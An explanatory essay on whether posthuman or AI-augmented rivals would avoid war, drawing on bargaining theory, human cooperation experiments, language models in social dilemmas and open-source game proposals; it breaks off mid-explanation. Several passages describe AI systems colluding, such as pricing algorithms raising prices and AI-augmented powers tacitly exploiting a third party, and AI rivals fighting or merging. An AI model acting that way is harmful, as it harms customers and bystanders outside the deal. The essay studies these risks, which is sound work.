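# Would posthuman or AI-augmented rivals avoid war with one another?

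## Why capable rivals might still fight

Political scientists have long asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what people and machines may become as technology extends their abilities. Both lines of research bear on whether agents far more capable than present humans would stay at peace with one another. A common, hopeful answer is that they would settle their disputes, because war destroys value and they would be clever enough to see this.

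The discussion of *values handshakes* on the forum LessWrong gives one of the strongest statements of the claim that such rivals would avoid war. It imagines two superintelligent AI systems that could fight for the fate of the galaxy. Either might lose and be destroyed, and both would put resources into arms that they could have used for their own goals. The winner might end up too weak to hold off a third party, and the loser might wreck the prize out of desperation, in the worst case by destroying the universe. Both could also predict who would win, and how, before fighting, which would make the fight redundant. They could instead merge through a values handshake, in which two systems that agree on their odds of victory, say 60 to 40, both rewrite themselves as one successor that holds both sets of values in that proportion.

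Much of this argument also applies to human leaders, who know that wars are costly and fight them anyway. They may be too foolish or short-sighted to act on what they know, in which case greater intelligence might help. But if something else keeps rivals from reaching a settlement, it could stop much more intelligent rivals too.

### Who the rivals might be

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. The three capacities Bostrom lists are healthspan, cognition and emotion. Here, posthumans are descendants of present humans whose basic capacities far exceed ours. They might have altered genes or brain implants, or they might be uploaded minds, which run as software copied from a brain. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would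 be very good to live. He mentions conflict between humans and posthumans as one objection to creating them, then sets it aside.

The problem also arises with rivals that are not posthuman, such as AI systems, which might pursue goals of their own, and AI-augmented actors. An AI-augmented actor is run by ordinary people, but its decisions depend heavily on advanced AI. Examples are a firm or state that leaves its strategy or defence planning largely to AI.

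These groups would probably differ in their enhancement paths, meaning how they raise their capacities, in what direction and how fast. A child with altered genes takes about twenty years to grow up, while a software upgrade can take an afternoon, but differences in direction may matter more than differences in speed. *What Is Transhumanism?*, an introduction to the movement that favours such enhancement, predicts that drugs and gene therapy will modify personality as well as mood, for example by removing jealousy and increasing the capacity for empathy. One population could take up these treatments while its neighbour spent the same money on improving memory and concentration. After a few decades, the two might differ in what they want as much as in what they can do.

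Predictions about posthuman or AI-augmented rivals should be tentative. *Transhumanist Values* compares our position to that of chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions or the subtleties of human relationships. Groups that develop along different paths might find each other just as hard to understand.

### The range of settlements that beat war

The standard account of why rational opponents fight is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). It separates three kinds of explanation: leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, or they may be rational, take all the losses into account, and still fight. Fearon concentrates on the third kind. This makes his model a fair test of the claim that very capable agents would avoid war, because it assumes leaders have the good sense that such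 agents are expected to have.

He starts with the inefficiency puzzle. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to accept the war's final outcome without the war, even if one side expects to gain from it. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find, or could not keep, a deal that both preferred, not just why one of them found war attractive.

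Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10). A will therefore accept any share of at least 50, and B will let A have up to 70. Both sides do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70, which is called the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of victory and the two *c* terms are each side's costs of war.

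The width of the range equals the sum of the two sides' costs, so wars with lower costs are harder to avoid by bargaining. If machines did the fighting and the cost fell to 2 for each side, A's share would have to lie between 58 and 62. A bigger prize has the same effect, because the costs matter only in proportion to the stakes. With a prize of 1,000 and costs still at 10 each, the range shrinks to between 59 and 61 percent. A contest for a galaxy may therefore leave less room for error than a contest for a province, unless the war would do proportionally more damage.

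Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither side can have a taste for risk; he compares a leader who has one to a compulsive gambler. And the sides must be able to divide the prize. The *Conflict* section of an online textbook on AI safety lists indivisible prizes among the reasons AI agents might fight. Fearon takes this possibility less seriously, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, but domestic convention ruled that out. It is at least plausible that inventive negotiators with fewer conventions would find more ways to divide a prize.

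### What can defeat a settlement

If a range of acceptable deals exists, something must keep the sides out of it. Four things can:

- Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, and it can hide the range, as when a house sale collapses because the seller takes an honest last offer for a bluff.
- A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it later, as when two strangers trade by post and neither will send first.
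- Coordination fails when each side acts on a different idea of the peaceful outcome, as when two drivers meet on a single-track lane and each has counted on the other to reverse.
- Some preferences make fighting cheap or even welcome, as with a neighbour who gladly spends more on lawyers than the hedge is worth.

Fearon holds that private information and commitment problems explain nearly all war between rational states. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies these causes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and adds coordination failures and conflict-prone preferences. He believes these four causes are the only ones for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases, but argues for this only informally.

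Greater intelligence ought to prevent some disagreements about who would win. In the example, if B wrongly puts its own chance at 0.7, it will demand 60 while A still demands 50, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon traces such disagreements to three sources: emotional bias, the complexity of war, and private information. More intelligent rivals could be less biased and better able to analyze a complex war. But intelligence may not solve the problem of private information, because each side has reasons to withhold it or lie about it.

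The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows that cleverness may do little to prevent war. Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if his side attacked at once, and his estimate was better founded because Japan had a much better intelligence service. According to Fearon, most historians agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Japanese could not just announce how good their army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Japan instead used its better knowledge in the attack. This is only one war, and AI systems might be able to prove such claims in ways that the Japanese government could not, a possibility that Clifton takes seriously.

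Rivals can face commitment problems even with perfect knowledge. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a promise, neither can trust the other. The same problem arises in the example if striking first adds 15 points to the attacker's chance of winning. After subtracting the 10-point cost of war, A could expect 65 from a surprise attack and B could expect 45. Deterring both would take 110, but there is only 100 to share. Both sides would still prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war without a surprise attack, but no split would hold, because at least one side would gain by striking first. Fearon doubts that wars often start this way, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason like gunslingers. He thinks an attacker's advantage more likely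 narrows the range of acceptable splits and makes other problems worse. A rival's expected growth can also create a commitment problem, in which case the weakening side may prefer to fight early.

The sources disagree about coordination. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two or three states would miss a peace they all wanted if coordination were the only obstacle, because they could talk. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is less sure that talk helps. He uses Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but will lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to run after a rabbit themselves. Clifton has a different worry, that agents may commit to demands before they know what the other side has committed to, and intelligence does not obviously solve that problem.

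Rivals can avoid war even when one of the four causes is present. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Private information, for example, was surely present in many disputes that ended peacefully. We can use the four causes to identify when posthuman or AI-augmented rivals would be at risk of war, but not to estimate how often they would fight.

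### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Most safeguards against war between rivals rely on deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates deterrence by denial with a parked car. Cameras, an anti-theft device or an empty back seat will send most thieves to an easier target. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target just as exposed but threatens to harm the attacker afterwards.

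Both kinds fit into the bargaining example. Suppose A holds only 40 of the prize. War is worth 50 to A, so A would gain by attacking. B can threaten reprisals that raise A's wartime losses from 10 to 30, or build defences that cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. Either way, war is now worth only 30 to A, so A does better to keep its 40. Reprisals also widen the bargaining range, which now runs from 30 to 70. Defences shift it in B's favour, to between 30 and 50, so A has reason to resent them and perhaps to stop B from finishing them.

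That resentment is close to what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. According to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. General enhancement makes the second condition hard to meet. A programme that doubles the ability of a population's engineers will improve both its hospitals and its missiles, and an outsider cannot easily tell which the programme is for.

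Fearon cautions that mutual fear may explain why rivals arm but does not by itself explain why they fight, since frightened rivals can still bargain. An arms race leads to war only if the rivals also have private information or face a commitment problem.

### Finding peace and wanting it

Clifton separates two questions that are often conflated: whether capable agents can find a peaceful settlement and make it hold, and whether they want one. AI systems might fail to avoid a war that is bad by their own standards, or they might not consider the war bad at all, however terrible it is for everyone else. An agent driven by pure spite, or one that would rather punish forever than accept less than its demand, can easily find a settlement but does not want it. Clifton thinks such extremes unlikely, but milder versions shrink the set of deals that an agent prefers to fighting, and so worsen every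 other cause of war.

Intelligence and openness may help agents avoid war if they already want peace, but do little if they do not. What agents want can also change, which is a problem for any treaty. Jervis points out that a state content with its position today cannot bind its future governments to stay content, because values shift and leaders change. Posthumans could rewrite their own temperaments, so the parties to a treaty might want quite different things within a few years.

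Nine cases bear on these questions. Experiments on intelligence and cooperation, and proposals for AI systems that could prove their intentions to each other, help show how far ability alone brings peace. Proposals to increase empathy raise the question of whether changing what agents want would work better. Simulated nuclear crises show how current language models behave when they play rival leaders. The other five concern groups that enhance themselves in different ways or at different speeds, and whether bans, deterrence, agreements or a single world authority could keep them from war.

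## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Most experiments on whether cleverer people cooperate more use a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. An arms race can have the same structure if each side would rather arm, whatever its rival does, but both would rather save money by having neither arm than have both arm.

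The game is a simple model of a commitment problem, which repeated play can partly solve. A player who cheats in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later ones, so a good enough prospect of future rounds can make honesty the better strategy.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Let *T* be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation, and *P* the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. Both play grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good.

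A player who keeps cooperating can expect *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A player who cheats now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a 2016 working paper that became a journal article in 2019, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave each player 48 points for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 50 for cheating a cooperator, who then got 12. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. The experiments used probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, both far above that threshold.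 At 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth 192 points, while cheating at the start, followed by mutual defection, is worth 50 + 75 = 125. At 0.5, cooperation is worth 96 points and cheating 75.

The threshold only shows that cooperation can last between players who already expect it of each other. Mutual defection is stable too, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Someone facing a stranger therefore has to guess how many of the other players will return cooperation. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector gets 87 points, 13 fewer than by defecting from the start. Against another conditional cooperator, the same player gets 67 points more than by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better bet if more than about 16 percent of the others are conditional cooperators. At 0.5 the required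 share rises to about 38 percent, so cooperation breaks down much more easily.

Neither calculation includes a term for intelligence, so if more intelligent players do better, it must be because they understand the incentives better, act on them more reliably, or expect different things of each other.

### What cleverer players did

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, a college admission test. But Proto and colleagues point out that students at different universities differ in many ways besides their test scores, and any of those differences could explain the result.

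Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel measured each player's intelligence with the Raven test, a set of picture puzzles in which the player completes a pattern. They found that a pair's average score helped predict whether both would cooperate. High scorers were also more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

Proto and colleagues went further and sorted people by test score before they played. Students at the University of Warwick took a 30-item Raven test, and the researchers split each intake at the median. The two halves came back a day or two later for separate sessions. The researchers did not tell participants how they had formed the groups, and when they later asked about 100 of them, only one or two guessed that intelligence was involved. Students played for 30 to 45 minutes, moving to another anonymous partner each time the computer ended a match.

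With a continuation probability of 0.75, the 66 high scorers and 64 low scorers cooperated at similar rates over the first five matches. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40 percent. The researchers also ran the shorter version of the game and three other games with different payoffs.

| Game | Continuation probability | Players | Immediate gain from breaking a good arrangement | Difference between high and low scorers |
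|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 130 | 2 points | Large |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 110 | 2 points | Little, leaving out one session |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 0.75 | 104 | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.75 | 102 | None | None in how often they coordinated |
| Stag hunt | 0.75 | The same 102 | None | None |

The stag hunt models Rousseau's story of the hunters. Two players who both hunt the stag get 48 each, and one who goes after the hare gets 25 whatever the other does. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns. High scorers found this solution more often, by more than 10 percentage points, though the two groups earned about the same. The fourth game adds a compromise that is better for the pair than taking turns, and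 a temptation to abandon it.

Intelligence mattered only in the games where players were tempted to cheat. A stag hunter who deserts a willing partner loses immediately and may lose again later. A player who cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 points now but loses points afterwards, and has to keep that later loss in mind every round. Psychologists have found that people with lower test scores more often fail to apply a rule at the right moment, even when they understand it and can state it, which is called goal neglect. The low scorers at Warwick showed something similar, defecting more often straight after a round in which both players had cooperated.

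Such lapses made up only about 2.5 percent of choices overall after mutual cooperation, but small differences in the lapse rate add up over repeated rounds. If each player lapses 2 percent of the time, a pair has about an 89 percent chance of playing three more rounds without a lapse. If each lapses 8 percent of the time, the chance is about 61 percent. Each lapse also invites retaliation and gives the partner a reason to expect less cooperation from the next stranger.

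The low scorers also chose worse strategies. The researchers estimated that 44 percent of them defected constantly in the last five matches, compared with 4 percent of the high scorers. In the low-scoring sessions, constant defection earned about 29 points a round, while conditional cooperation would have earned 36. Some of the difference in defection came from experience, because high scorers decided faster and so played more matches. After equal numbers of rounds, the estimates were 43 percent for low scorers and 21 percent for high scorers, which is still a large gap but about half the size.

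In the shorter game, with a continuation probability of 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where it rose. This rules out the idea that clever people are simply nicer. The researchers treat the exceptional session as an anomaly, which excludes a quarter of the high-scoring sessions, but it may not have been a fluke. About 40 percent of the high scorers became conditional cooperators, almost exactly the 38 percent break-even point, so the group could easily move toward either cooperation or defection. Only 23 percent of the low scorers became conditional cooperators, so defection was the better choice for them, given how the others played.

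Questionnaire answers support the same conclusion. High and low scorers were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Proto and colleagues conclude that "intelligence modulates the response to incentives, rather than directly determining behavior". If so, a very intelligent player should cooperate when it benefits them and defect when it doesn't.

Single-round games test the second half of that prediction. Here δ is zero, which is below the threshold of 0.08, so a player who cares only about points should defect. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the result its title describes, and suggests that clever people more easily grasp what is unnatural about the laboratory, such as an anonymous partner whom they will never meet again. But the evidence from single encounters is mixed. In a trust game that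 Burks and colleagues ran in 2009, the first player could send money to a second, who could then return some of it. People with higher scores sent more, although a purely selfish player would send nothing. As second movers, they returned more to generous partners and less to mean ones.

Temperament mattered less than intelligence in the long run. In separate Warwick sessions, groups of agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and considerate, started out cooperating about 10 percentage points more than disagreeable groups, but most of that gap had disappeared by the end. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious about being cheated. Selfish players in this game had every reason to cooperate once they understood it, so good will could add little. It may matter more between rivals who lack that incentive.

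### When abilities are unequal

The sorted sessions grouped people of similar ability, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), by the same team, compared sorted and mixed groups at the University of Heidelberg. Of the 214 students, 108 played in sorted sessions and 106 in mixed ones. The payoffs were as before, and the continuation probability was 0.75.

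Cooperation and average earnings were higher in the mixed sessions than in the sorted sessions taken together, because low scorers learned to cooperate faster when they played with high scorers. In the first 20 matches, low scorers on their own cooperated about 22 percentage points less than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round. High scorers lost from mixing at first. On their own, they cooperated about 10 percentage points more than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more per round, but that advantage disappeared in the second half.

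The high scorers also became harsher in mixed sessions. If a partner defected while they cooperated, they were less likely to cooperate again than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players adjust their strategies to the play they encounter, and players of lower ability make more mistakes in carrying out a plan. These mistakes can be losing track of where one is in the plan or pressing the wrong button. Conditional strategies suffer when mistakes are common, because each mistake can set off a round of punishment, while constant defection involves nothing to keep track of. In the model, a higher error rate leads to harsher play, with more players defecting from the start.

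Fudenberg and colleagues found in 2012 that players became more forgiving when the experimenter, rather than their partner, caused an error. A far more capable group might make similar allowances for a weaker neighbour that kept breaking agreements by accident, or it might decide that such an unreliable neighbour is not worth dealing with.

The Heidelberg players did not know who was more intelligent, whereas real rivals usually have some idea of who is ahead. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players trusted a partner less when they knew that the partner was less intelligent. In a version of the battle of the sexes where the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the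 outcome they preferred, and coordination suffered. This is worrying for groups on different enhancement paths, because the stronger side may be able to cooperate but not expect the weaker side to manage it.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Studies of AI systems are less encouraging than the Warwick sessions. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One test was a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each model had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. In a group of more than two, a contributor gets back less than it puts in, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, contributed 96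 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Keeping the points earns the most in a single round, so o1 made the same choice as clever defectors in single-round human games. But Li and Shirado also ran repeated games, and groups with more reasoning models earned less in total there too. That is harder to reconcile with the Warwick results, where students who reasoned better earned more. Practice may explain the difference. Those students began no more cooperative than anyone else and learned over dozens of matches, while a language model may treat each game as a textbook problem and give the standard answer for selfish players.

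Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The comparison shows that better reasoning can come with less cooperation, but not that this will continue as models improve. The games also involve no weapons, unlike the simulated nuclear crises in which researchers have since placed language models.

Other kinds of AI have learned to cooperate in harmful ways. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The sellers are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cutting prices is defection. The algorithms learn to cooperate, and customers pay more. Two AI-augmented powers might similarly keep the peace with each other by agreeing, openly or tacitly, to exploit a third.

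### Would more capable AI be more cooperative?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot expect cooperation to arise as a by-product of greater capability. It criticises developers for training AI systems on fixed data and testing them against fixed benchmarks, which do not respond to what the system does. Once in use, the system acts among people, institutions and other AI systems that do respond.

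The opening example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has done its job well.

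The technical version of the argument starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent learning to act. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Those probabilities and rewards do not depend on the agent's policy, which is its way of behaving. When others adapt to the policy, the probabilities change as the policy does, and the situation becomes a game with several players. Trivedi and colleagues add that aggressive optimisation undermines itself, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. Greater capability can therefore make the problem worse.

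They also stress that such games usually have several stable outcomes, and that individual intelligence does not guarantee a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.5, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both stable, but most groups of bright students still moved towards defection.

The argument weakens the hope of peace less than its title suggests. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case as an AI that can predict everything except how others will respond to its deployment. Such an AI would be a poor negotiator, but the description assumes that it cannot learn to predict those responses. A system that practised against adaptive opponents, or went on learning after its release, might improve as the Warwick students did within 45 minutes. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing systems against opponents that adapt. The disagreement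 is over whether the usual methods will produce the ability to predict others' responses anyway, as they have produced skill in coding. Li and Shirado's results give some reason for doubt, while the pricing algorithms show that systems can at least learn to respond to each other.

Trivedi and colleagues also define cooperation differently, as the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This process may include competition. An AI could be uncooperative in this sense by wrecking a market, without coming close to starting a war.

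*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Several of the report's seven risk factors, including private information and a lack of trust or credible commitment, closely resemble the four causes of conflict discussed earlier from Clifton, who co-wrote the report.

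The claim by Hammond and colleagues that matters most for the question of war is that loyal AI would not be enough to prevent it. If two states each have an AI system that does exactly what its government wants, and the governments want incompatible things, the systems will be in conflict too. The values-handshake argument assumes that such systems would serve their governments better by finding a settlement, but that depends on whether the settlement would hold. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments can be too weak, but also too strong, since an agent that can bind itself can make threats or lock itself into a mistake. One remedy they want researchers to explore is letting agents inspect or simulate each other, which resembles the games between programs that read each other's code.

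### From laboratory games to posthuman rivals

The finding about lapses seems most likely to carry over from humans to posthumans. Posthumans who kept track of their agreements and did not break them by accident would avoid conflicts that begin with a mistake and grow through retaliation. They might also learn sooner which neighbours return cooperation. Even this means extrapolating a long way. In the Heidelberg study, the low scorers had IQs between 76 and 106 and the high scorers between 102 and 127, and all of them could probably have worked out the best arrangement by looking at the payoffs. The high scorers came close to full cooperation, so more intelligent players would have had little room to improve. Harder games might show a bigger benefit from intelligence, or a different one.

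The Warwick experiments also removed problems that real rivals would face. The computer showed each player exactly what the other had done after every round, paid the promised points and decided by chance when the match would end. No player could build up a secret advantage, dispute what had happened or refuse to stop. A state that suspects its neighbour of a hidden weapons programme must work out for itself whether the neighbour has defected before it can decide whether to retaliate, and the neighbour may be clever enough to make that very hard.

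The stakes were also tiny. A point was worth 0.4 pence, so cheating a cooperator gained a player 0.8 pence. If the temptation payoff *T* were 80 instead of 50, with everything else unchanged, the continuation probability needed to support cooperation would rise from 0.08 to 0.58. A probability of 0.5 would then be too low, and a more intelligent player would see this more quickly.

The players also had equal power, in that each could punish the other just as severely. Players in the mixed groups differed in skill, but a clever student's defection did no more damage than anyone else's. If a much weaker neighbour refused to cooperate with a posthuman group, the refusal might barely harm the posthuman group. *P* would then be close to *R* for the stronger side, and the threshold close to 1.

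The biggest gap in these experiments is that no player could eliminate another. The victim of cheating in the prisoner's dilemma always survives to retaliate, and the threshold for cooperation depends on that. Suppose an attack has some chance of destroying the rival. If it succeeds, the attacker collects both players' shares, 96 points a round, for as long as the game lasts. If it fails, both players defect from then on and get 25 points each a round. With a one-in-three chance of success, the attacker can expect nearly 49 points in each later round, compared with 48 from cooperating. Attacking then earns more in both the current round and later ones, so no continuation probability is high enough to prevent it.

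This example favors the attacker because it assumes that war damages nothing. If a successful attack destroyed half of what was at stake, the winner would collect only 48 points a round. The same one-in-three gamble would then yield an average of about 33 points in each later round, and cooperation would again be the better choice as long as the players expected enough future rounds. Attack would also be less attractive if the loser could still strike back.

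## AI systems that could prove their intentions to each other

Rivals outside the laboratory often have to guess at each other's strength and cannot always trust each other's promises. AI systems might overcome both problems, because one program can inspect another far more closely than people can inspect each other. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine this possibility in the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which is also the source of the four causes of conflict described earlier. They think that this kind of inspection could prevent many wars, but that even extremely capable systems might sometimes fight when every side would have preferred a settlement.

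### Bargaining with a rival of unknown strength

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that war would cost each side 10. This time A does not know how strong B is. A would win with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. War is therefore worth 10 to a weak B (20 − 10) and 50 to a strong B (60 − 10), and B will accept any offer worth at least that much.

| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong |
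|---|---|---|
| 10 | B accepts and A keeps 90 | War, worth 30 to A |
| 50 | B accepts and A keeps 50 | B accepts and A keeps 50 |

An offer between 10 and 50 is more than a weak B needs and too little to satisfy a strong one. If A thinks B is strong with probability *q*, the low offer is worth 90(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 90 − 60*q*, to A, which is more than 50 whenever *q* is below two thirds. If A puts the probability at 0.3, it expects 72 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30% chance of war.

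A need not have made a mistake, since its estimate of 0.3 may be accurate. A strong B could announce its strength, but a weak B would make the same announcement, because it would get 50 instead of 10 if A believed it.

This would change if B could prove that it was strong. Peace would then save the two sides 20 between them, and an even split of the saving would give B 60 and A 40, 10 more for each than war. The ability to prove strength can also expose a weak B, because a strong B has every reason to show its strength and A can take a refusal as a sign of weakness. If there are many levels of strength, the strongest reveal theirs first, the next strongest then gain nothing by staying hidden among the rest, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling, and Clifton notes that it can sometimes reveal all the private information without anyone being forced to disclose it.

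### Showing strength without showing weakness

Unravelling fails if proving strength also reveals something the other side could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country, B, with a weak point in one of two places. If its rival, A, makes a sneak attack on the right place, A gains 15 and B loses 30. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 20. As long as A has to guess, it would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't. But inspectors who come to assess B's army will also find the weak point. Even if A then offered B 60, a sneak attack would leave B with 30, less than the 50 it could have had by refusing the inspection and going to war.

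The remedy is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its strength only if A has already bound itself not to use the other things it learns. Software suits this kind of inspection because it can be deleted afterward, while human inspectors would remember what they saw. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine that each AI puts a copy of itself in a secure box, a closed computing environment where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each side has committed to and report only what the commitments allow. If either copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. A would learn that B was strong without learning B's weak point. This requires no mediator to judge the dispute, but both sides would have to trust the box.

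DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rivals with these abilities always have a settlement available that is both efficient and stable. A settlement is efficient if no other would make one rival better off without making another worse off. Each rival commits to reveal its information and play its part if all the others have made matching commitments. If one rival hasn't done so, the rest withhold their information from it and keep its payoff as low as they can. Earlier theorems covered only settlements in which no rival could gain by lying about itself. This result doesn't need that restriction, because the rivals can verify what the others disclose.

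The theorem shows that a good settlement exists, but not that the agents will choose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are as transparent as it requires.

### Building a joint successor

Disclosure does little to help rivals who already know each other's strength but cannot trust each other's promises. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site they cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so.

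AI systems could commit to a treaty by building a new system whose goal is to carry it out. In the most extreme version, the values handshake, the rivals merge into the new system, but a more modest version might control only the site and enough force to guard it. Neither side would then have to rely on the other's future leaders to keep the treaty.

The handover would still be dangerous, because a side that gave up its weapons first would briefly be at the mercy of the other. The rivals could reduce the danger by transferring weapons in small batches, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. They would also need to check that the successor had the agreed goal and that nobody had hidden a different goal in it.

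### Cooperation between identical programs

Promises can also depend on each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each party commits itself on condition that the other does too. Shops do something similar when they promise to match a competitor's price. This discourages the competitor from cutting prices, which benefits the shops at their customers' expense.

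Players can make such promises very precisely by writing them as programs. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. One example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs. Each player gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12.

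Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The two programs match, so each player gets 48. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 25. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is stable, even though there is no second round in which to punish cheating. In 2004 Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pair a program equilibrium.

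Programs can support many other outcomes in the same way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself. Stable outcomes include very unequal ones and mutual defection, so the players still have to choose which outcome their programs should enforce.

Matching code is also a poor basis for peace between strangers. The program, called CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an extra space in one copy would make both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Groups that had enhanced themselves in different ways would almost certainly run different code, even if they were all peaceful.

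### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. As long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this is much harder to see. Each defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, which seems to depend on the other first proving the same about it. Both searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s.

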